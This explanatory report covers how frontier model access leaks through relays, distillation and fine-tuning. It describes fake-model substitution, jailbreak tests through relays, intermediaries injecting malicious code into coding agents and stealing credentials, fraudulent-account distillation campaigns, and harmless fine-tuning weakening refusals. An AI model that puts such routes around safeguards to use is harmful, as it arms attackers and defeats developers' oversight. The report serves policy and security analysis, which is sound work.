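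Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind customers and their own users to Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported regions. Customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that forbids resale unless Anthropic expressly approves it. An archived version of that clause in Anthropic's terms did not mention resale.

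Approved resellers pass these duties on. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's terms from the reseller Carahsoft contains the same usage policy, region policy and duty to cooperate. The duty to cooperate helps mainly once Anthropic is suspicious enough to ask, so it is weaker than an obligation to look for misuse and report it unprompted.

The largest change in who sees prompts has been on cloud platforms. Before Fable 5, companies using Claude on Amazon Bedrock could keep their data inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched there with only one permitted setting, which sends prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30-day retention and allows human review. AWS's *Data retention* lists the same restriction for Fable 5, and AWS blocks requests to models that require retention if the customer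 has opted to keep no data. TomAnthony's post *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos* quotes Amazon's explanation that retention lets Anthropic detect misuse that a single exchange doesn't reveal.

This restores some of the monitoring that a cloud intermediary had removed, but honest customers lose some privacy. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complains that Amazon has given up its neutrality and become a mere passthrough. That complaint is fair for a bank that chose Bedrock to keep its prompts away from the model's developer.

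The terms still allow exceptions. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default and says that customers can't opt out on third-party platforms. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes an arrangement for certain models in which Amazon stores and checks the data itself and doesn't share it with the developer. Eligible customers are exempt from even this arrangement until the end of 2026. Where it applies, Amazon can look for patterns among its own customers, but neither company can easily spot a person who splits a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API.

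The table compares the usual position in each channel.

| Channel | Who can read the prompts | Who can keep records | Whom the developer can ask about a suspicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The platform's systems; the developer where data sharing applies | The platform, the developer or both, depending on the model | The cloud company and its customer |
| Disclosed aggregator | The aggregator and whoever runs the model | Both | The aggregator, under its contract |
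| Application maker | The maker and whoever runs the model | Both | The maker, which must answer for its users |
| Relay | The operator and whoever runs the model | Both, but the developer's records name the wrong customer | The account holder, who may be fictitious or have sold the account |

An aggregator or application maker can hide a user's identity from the developer, just as a relay can. But it has a business to lose, so it has a reason to comply when the developer asks it to identify or remove a user, whereas a relay operator gains nothing by answering.

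### The CISPA audit

Everything so far assumes that the relay delivers the model it advertises. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tested that assumption between September and December 2025. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), calls the services "shadow APIs". It covers only services that sell access through their own credentials, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests, so it excludes disclosed aggregators such as OpenRouter.

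The team found these relays through scientific papers. It started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences and identified 92 projects that used language model APIs. Of those projects, 21 called at least one relay. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the relays' addresses, which led to more papers and relays, and continued until it found no new ones. It ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the services, and four services had shut down by the time of writing.

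Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 services in depth. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one service). The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the audit provides no direct evidence about Claude.

The largest gap was on a medical exam, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the relays, a difference of up to 47.21 percentage points. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the relays. Most other gaps were much smaller. In mathematics and science, one relay averaged only 2.64 points below the official services.

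The researchers also tried four known jailbreak techniques and had another model score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 officially and about 0.67 through the relays. With another, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through one relay. The finding that harmfulness can nearly double comes from this second result, but both scores are very low, and the rise was less than a tenth as large as Gemini's fall in absolute terms.

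So the audit doesn't support the claim that relays simply strip out the safeguards. The lower scores may have the same cause as the poor exam results, since a model that gives worse answers in general may also give less useful answers to harmful requests. A change in either direction is a problem for safety researchers, because they may publish a result about a model they did not test.

Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test that checked which model was answering. Another three matched the right model but gave answers unusually far from its normal ones.

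### How a fingerprint test works

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it because the answer is often wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists a small Microsoft model that identified itself as GPT-4 and an Alibaba model whose answer named DeepMind. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

LLMmap, the tool that the CISPA team used, relies on differences in how models answer. A good test question produces answers that, on average, differ a lot between two models but only a little when the same model runs under different instructions and settings. Questions about a model's own training can work well even when the answers are made up, because made-up answers tend to differ between models.

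The tester sends a short series of these questions. A separate program turns the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the nearest entry in a database of known models. Pasquini and colleagues report over 95% accuracy on 42 model versions with as few as eight questions. The CISPA team checked the tool, LLMmap, on six endpoints whose true models the team knew. It wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%.

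At that error rate, chance would produce about one false alarm in 24 tests, so 11 failures are unlikely to be just noise. But the three honest endpoints in the check simply served the model they claimed. A commercial relay may add instructions, shorten prompts, reuse old answers or change how long the model reasons, and any of these can alter the answers without replacing the model.

In four of the 11 failures, the endpoint matched a stronger or newer model from the same family as the one on sale. For instance, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o. An operator trying to save money would be unlikely to do that deliberately, so some failures may reflect careless configuration or confusion between related models.

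Seven failures matched a cheaper, weaker or older model, which fits the suspicion of fraud better. For example, the GPT-5 sold by two relays most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, where a model that small should have done far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the fingerprint was wrong, or that the relay sent only some requests to the small model.

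Passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee the full service either. The audit's most dramatic result, the 47-point gap, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the correct model at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the operators had turned off or cut its reasoning to save money. Qian cites the gap as an example of model swapping, although the model passed the identity test. Qian also says the researchers audited 17 proxies, but they audited three.

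### Newer tests with stronger models

Wu and colleagues' study is more relevant to the models on sale in late 2026. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version could answer and cheaper models usually couldn't, asked each question five times, and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's. They tested from the United States and only used relays that had an English interface and took cards or PayPal, so their sample leaves out much of the Chinese market.

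In the first round, seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Two of the cheaper relays answered about 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official service got nearly all of them right. But 11 of the 20 relays showed no clear difference from the official service.

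The results also changed when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, with seven of 35 relay-model combinations gaining or losing a flag. One relay had passed for Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes claimed that events from late 2025 and early 2026 had not happened yet, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. This suggests that some requests were going to an older model.

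Partial replacement is hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls it dilution and lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna triggered a flag only 4% of the time. *KBF* (2026), which tests models with questions at the edge of their factual knowledge, reports detecting all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 controls. But those tests compared known models, and a commercial relay can mix models or recognise a test.

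A service can also fail an accuracy test for innocent reasons. In an early trial, Opus 5 answered six of 40 questions correctly at first and 20 of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the instruction caused the difference, but it shows that a few words around a question may greatly affect accuracy. They therefore report differences in behaviour and don't accuse any operator of substituting a model.

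### What the buyer gives up

Some relay customers pay for a powerful model but receive a weaker one, at least part of the time. This fraud gives some accidental protection, because it keeps dangerous capabilities from customers who were not supposed to have them. The customer still sends the relay every prompt, including any code, passwords or plans it contains.

An operator can alter a model's answers as well as read the logs. Many programmers now use agents, programs that let a model run commands on the user's machine, and an altered answer can make the agent run something harmful. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries and found nine that inserted malicious code. Seventeen intermediaries touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency. Wu and colleagues confirmed no insertions in 3,332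 responses, but they did not run an agent or expose credentials, so their test could have missed attacks launched only against valuable targets.

Even an honest operator can expose its customers if it buys access from someone careless or dishonest. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoys, and strangers' coding sessions soon ran through them. The 440 sessions contained 99 credentials, and in 401 of the sessions the agent was already running without asking its user for approval.

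A criminal who uses a relay is therefore anonymous to the developer but not necessarily to the relay's operator, who may have both the prompts and a record of payment through Alipay or WeChat. That evidence could help a blackmailer as well as an investigator, and the developer has no right to see it.

### Do identity-based safeguards fail behind relays?

Qian argues that a relay undermines identity checks and account suspension, because the developer can't link behaviour to a person and closing an account doesn't deny that person access.

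A control can still be worthwhile if it makes access through a reseller more expensive, worse or harder to use at scale. Price probably deters few buyers, though, because relays usually charge far less than the official price, and the discounts are large enough to outweigh the extra charges that some relays add. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, and at least one charged for them.

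Lower quality is a better argument, but it applies mostly to careless buyers. Nine of the 20 relays in Wu and colleagues' sample were never flagged, although the researchers couldn't retest one of the nine. Deposits were $15 or less, so a patient buyer could try several relays and keep the best. The buyer couldn't be sure that relay would stay good, which matters more for a long project than for a single question.

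Closing accounts could plausibly limit the scale of attacks, but nobody has measured this effect. Closures interrupt service, and an attacker working on thousands of targets needs steady service. However, operators pool accounts to keep heavy users supplied, and coding already requires a lot of tokens.

Qian is right about attribution, but how much a relay helps an attacker, such as the terrorist in her example, depends on the kind of request. If one answer is dangerous by itself, the classifiers can detect it whoever asks, and the relay gives him little beyond anonymity and perhaps more attempts after a ban. If the danger comes from a long series of questions that each look harmless, the developer has to connect them to the same person, and a relay makes that much harder.

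## Can a capability be carried away in a model's outputs?

A developer can close a relay's account, but it can't take back the answers the account has already received. A company can use those answers for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The company then has the student's weights, and none of the teacher's access controls apply to them.

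### What the student learns

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Distillation adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives a high probability to whatever the teacher would write. The trainer measures the gap between student and teacher with a formula called a loss, and training lowers the loss.

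Let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some point in a text, and q(v) the student's probability for the same token. A developer that is shrinking its own model can see all the teacher's probabilities. The usual loss at that point is then

full-probability loss = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v.

This is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. An outsider who uses an API normally gets the text without the full probabilities. If the teacher wrote the token y, the loss is

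text-only loss = −ln q(y),

and the trainer adds this up over the whole answer. It is the same loss that developers use when they fine-tune a model on text written by people.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The full-probability loss is 0.227, and training on it moves all three of the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. If the student sees only the teacher's text, that text will probably be "Canberra", for a loss of 0.511. The student learns to favour Canberra, but that one answer doesn't show it how the teacher ranks the other two cities.

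If the outsider asked the same question many times, the text-only loss would average 0.602, which is the full-probability loss of 0.227 plus 0.375 from the teacher's own randomness. The student can't change the 0.375, so both losses push it towards the same result. An API that hides the probabilities therefore makes copying slower and more expensive, but it doesn't change what the student learns to imitate.

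The student's maker may not want an exact copy of the teacher. It can keep only the teacher's answers that pass a check, such as code that runs, and so train the student on answers that are better than the teacher's average.

A developer training a student model on a teacher's outputs may also want the teacher's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text that customers can't see in full, and a student trained only on the final answers misses the steps. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. These reconstructions may differ from how the model reached its answers, but they could still be useful for training if the steps are sound.

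Some uses of a teacher fall outside these formulas. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and that laboratories use Claude to write practice tasks. When the teacher grades, the student makes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Imitation mostly pulls a student towards its teacher's level, but a student that learns from grades could in principle do better than its teacher on tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write.

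### The accusations and their standing

In a February report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through relays. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the alleged exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The report doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution.

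On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum on the matter, NSTM-4, which Digital Policy Alert summarises in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, wrote that foreign campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract American models' capabilities, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He cited information in the government's possession as evidence, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes from the Financial Times.

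The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave more detail in a joint advisory on 8 September. The advisory is numbered AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

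Two days later, Anthropic made new claims about seven Chinese laboratories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) carries the Reuters account, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for more of the companies. The table combines these figures with the February counts and the student models that the agencies named, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists.

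| Company | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's February report | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's September report | Student models in the agencies' advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused | M2 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July | V3 and R1 |
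| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July | Accused, for reasoning data |
| StepFun | Not accused | Not accused | Step 4 |
| Xiaomi, SenseTime | Not accused | Accused | Not accused |

In June Anthropic had already told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two counts can't be added. The June count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the September count 1.6 million. The traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

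Not every exchange in these counts was necessarily training data. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal training systems and to research model designs, which is ordinary engineering work, though Alibaba wasn't supposed to have access. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, including about 300,000 in ten days from people who thought they were using Moonshot's model Kimi. Those customers got Claude's answers directly, whatever Moonshot did with the answers afterwards.

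The government's advisory isn't fully independent of Anthropic's claims, so a detail that appears in both may have only one source. Both describe MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts.

The agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1. According to SecureWorld's summary, the teacher models they list include four Claude models, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those teachers was on sale, so they can only have helped with later versions. The evidence for the original R1 is older and weaker. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's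 API in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, also spoke of substantial evidence but did not make it public.

The agencies added that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop paraphrased them as saying that political leaders tacitly encourage the practice, which goes further than the quoted words.

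### The replies

The companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment in September (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Moonshot has since told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's architecture, not distillation (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

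China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to a PC Gamer headline. In September the commerce ministry said the advisory had no basis in fact or law. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that American companies have themselves reported distilling Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

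The ministry's point about neutrality does little to answer its accusers, because they agree with it. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and the agencies also acknowledged legitimate uses. The dispute is about fake accounts and missing permission, and the ministry answered those accusations with only a general denial.

Its complaint about "overly broad geographic restrictions" has more substance. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so even a Chinese laboratory willing to pay full price and follow every other rule would have to break the region rule. Some of what the Americans describe as evasion is what anyone in China must do to use Claude at all. That doesn't excuse the scale of the evasion, or the use of Claude's answers to build a competitor.

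Chinese officials have been a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). They made no concrete commitments.

### What 16 million exchanges would amount to

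Anthropic's report gives a number of exchanges but not their length or price. The following calculation is an illustration, and both of its inputs apart from the number of exchanges are assumptions:

- 16 million exchanges × 2,000 output tokens each = 32 billion tokens
- 32 billion tokens × $25 per million = $800,000

The bill would be $200,000 if the average answer had 500 tokens and $3.2 million if it had 8,000. The customer also pays for the text it sends. But a buyer who got the usual relay discount of 70 to 90% would pay only $80,000 to $240,000 for the 32 billion tokens.

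On the same assumptions, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would come to 302 billion tokens and cost about $7.6 million. The 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost $7,500. Any company that can afford to train a large model can afford these sums, so the practical limit is how many requests it can make before the developer notices.

In one of the advisory's best-known claims, the agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for the cost of training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But on the assumptions above, a million exchanges would cost only $50,000, less than 1% of that figure. The objection makes sense only if the cost of the data means what American developers spent on building the teacher model. That is a fair point about who paid for the progress, but no buyer of the data would count that spending as its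 own cost.

Thirty-two billion tokens would be at most a few per cent of the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. But it is a large amount for post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model reasons, writes code and uses tools. Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted those skills.

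### How much of the teacher reaches the student

The American government concedes in NSTM-4 that models from distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Defense One (2026). Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both statements can be true because a public test covers a limited set of skills, and a student model can do well on it by learning those skills and not much else.

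Reuters came to a similar view in a report carried by Khaleej Times, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for computing power, but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because an American model answers a hard question once and the team can use that answer in training repeatedly.

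The loss formulas help explain why the copy is partial. Training corrects the student only on the collected texts, so millions of exchanges about coding will do little to improve its answers on, say, contract law. A small student may also lack the capacity to fit all its training data. Long tasks are also hard to copy because the student trains on the teacher's text but must then continue from its own, including its mistakes, and the teacher's answers may contain few examples of how to recover from them.

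These limits are weaker when the student model is strong. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all pretrain their own large models, which already hold much of the relevant knowledge. Such a model may need the teacher's outputs mainly as examples of how to apply that knowledge, which takes much less data than learning a subject from scratch.

The size of the gain is unclear. The cleanest test would be to train the same student model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the results. Anthropic's February report contains no such comparison. The accused companies could run this test but have no reason to publish the results.

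### Do the safeguards come along?

Anthropic argues that illicit distillation is dangerous because the student model probably won't keep the teacher's safeguards. The way distillation works supports this, since customers never receive the safeguard classifiers. They do receive, as text, the refusals the teacher learned in training, and a student trained on enough of these would also learn to refuse. But someone collecting coding solutions has little use for refusals and will presumably discard them.

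The maker of a student model can add safeguards and decide what they protect. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek's models would steer away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to build in its own restrictions. People who warn about lost safeguards don't always mean the same ones. Anthropic worries about student models without protections against weapons and hacking, while Kratsios, according to Axios, was concerned about losing guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

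Anthropic says distilled models are "unlikely" to retain its safeguards but doesn't report testing one. A test would have to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the distilled model's developer doing or skipping safety training.

The teacher's classifiers still affect what a student can learn, because the answers they block never enter the student's training data. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, the more heavily guarded model, then gave up because its defences were harder to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The claim comes from the company that built the defences, but it is the most direct evidence so far that safeguards on a restricted capability held against a well-equipped distiller.

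The agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and SecureWorld reports that Moonshot sought skills including software engineering and mathematics. The classifiers were not meant to block ordinary work in those subjects. But a model that gets better at writing software will probably also get better at finding flaws in it, so screening answers one at a time can't fully prevent a model trained on them from gaining dangerous abilities.

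### How far distillation explains Chinese progress

American accounts vary on how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it part of the reason for their rapid progress. Anthropic says the advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities from American models, and the three agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went furthest, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would follow if they only imitated American models, but they also pretrain their own, and training on grades does not cap a model at the level of the American ones.

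Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it supports export controls on AI chips. It argues that people have wrongly taken apparent Chinese advances as evidence that the controls don't work, and that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips. The second claim is truer of learning from grades than of imitating text. The distiller doesn't have to run the teacher, and the computing needed to train on text rises roughly with the number of tokens, so imitating 32 billion tokens would take at most a few per cent of the computing that went into pretraining. Learning from grades takes more because the student has to generate many attempts of its own.

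Critics in China see a policy motive behind the campaign. An analysis from Fudan University describes NSTM-4 as part of a new round of technology controls that reflects American unease about Chinese open-source models. That may well be the motive, but we can't infer from it whether the exchanges took place or how much they helped.

If distillation matters, Chinese developers should slow down when American companies get better at stopping it. Recent events offer a rough test of this. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Zhipu had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights). One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

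This account comes from one anonymous source, who also expected new American limits on overseas computing to delay the model further. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind Zhipu's previous release, and projects of that size run late for many reasons. Zhipu has also released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters thanks to a new design. If that claim holds up, the company can still make progress without the larger model, but we still wouldn't know how much of GLM-5.4's training data came from elsewhere.

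Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation will hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner, because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing power will have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. This is consistent with the fact that even 32 billion tokens would be a small share of a model's training text. It also fits what people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters, that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If Chan is right, distillation could noticeably improve a good model within months, but its developer would still have to build that model first.

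## What happens to the safeguards when another company fine-tunes the model?

Most companies that fine-tune another company's model on their own data want a better legal assistant or support chatbot. They aren't trying to remove the model's safeguards, but they can weaken them without noticing.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that there are thousands of such companies and individuals and that the number is growing fast. One Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, though many of these clients may have used the models unchanged.

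### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning uses the same text-only loss as distillation. Each round of training, called a step, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model reproduces the company's examples. If the examples include no dangerous requests, the loss doesn't rise when the model stops refusing them, so nothing in the training protects the refusals.

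Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer sets r, called the rank, far below d and k. If the rank is 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives a table with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), so six trained numbers determine nine changes.

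The reduction is much greater for large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, so the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the total. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

This method cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When it adapted only some of the matrices, at rank 4, the file that stored the changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company can therefore store a hundred customised versions of a model in little more space than one takes up.

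A small file can change the model's behaviour a great deal, because the product BA can alter every entry of the weight matrix W. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites experiments in which a single rank-1 update made a model misbehave on subjects far from its training data.

### Who holds the weights

In hosted fine-tuning, the developer keeps the weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The customer cleans and uploads its data, and the developer trains the model on its own machines for a fee that depends on the amount of data. The developer then hosts the customised model and charges for each use. The legal technology companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters have built products on OpenAI models this way.

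With open weights, the company downloads the model and trains it wherever it likes. The table compares the two settings, and "vendor" in it means the company that fine-tunes the model.

| Part of the control | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Developer | Vendor, and anyone else who downloads them |
| Inspecting the training data | Developer and vendor | Vendor |
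| Testing the customised model | Developer and vendor | Vendor |
| Screening requests and answers | Developer; the vendor too, inside its product | Vendor, if it installs a filter |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer | The vendor can close its own service, but nobody can recall the copies |

Safeguard classifiers are separate models, so they don't change when a customer fine-tunes a model the developer hosts. If the developer runs them on the customised model, a dangerous request has to get past both the classifiers and any refusals that remain after fine-tuning. An open-weight model comes with only the protections in its weights, and the vendor decides whether to add others.

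A vendor may not know how the developer built the refusals or how to test them, and a developer can't foresee every use of its model. Williams and colleagues call this distributed responsibility. A hosted vendor could reasonably assume that the developer has checked the fine-tuned model, while the developer assumes that the vendor knows its own product.

The developer can screen the training data, as OpenAI did in 2023, but it then has to read its customers' data, which may be confidential. Screening also can't catch a dataset that contains nothing harmful but still weakens the model's refusals.

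The hosted experiments described below used general models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They are relevant to restricted models such as Mythos 5.2 only if the developer lets customers fine-tune those models. If it does, a vetted customer's fine-tuning might weaken the model's refusals on an account where the developer has already relaxed the classifiers.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known experiments on honest vendors are in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Each model went through the data once.

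To test the refusals, they wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
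| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of fully harmful answers rose from about 18 to about 105. Most answers still didn't get the worst score, so fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals without removing them. Malware and fraud were among the categories where refusals weakened most, which is a problem for a control on computer intrusion.

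The harmfulness rate generally rose further when Qi and colleagues trained Llama with careless settings, namely larger weight changes per step and smaller batches of examples. A vendor that tunes these settings only to improve its product wouldn't notice the increase unless it also tested whether the model still refused harmful requests.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped somewhat. With 250 examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding another 750 made no difference, and the rate stayed at around four times its level before fine-tuning.

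These were weak models by current standards, and GPT-3.5 without its refusals couldn't have given an attacker much help. But researchers have continued to find the effect in other kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that take sound as input, and how strong it is depends on the component that converts the sound into numbers.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys researchers' explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has learned to open every answer helpfully may keep helping even when the request is dangerous. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. A third is that a model tends to slip back towards what it learned in pretraining, which involved far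 more data than safety training.

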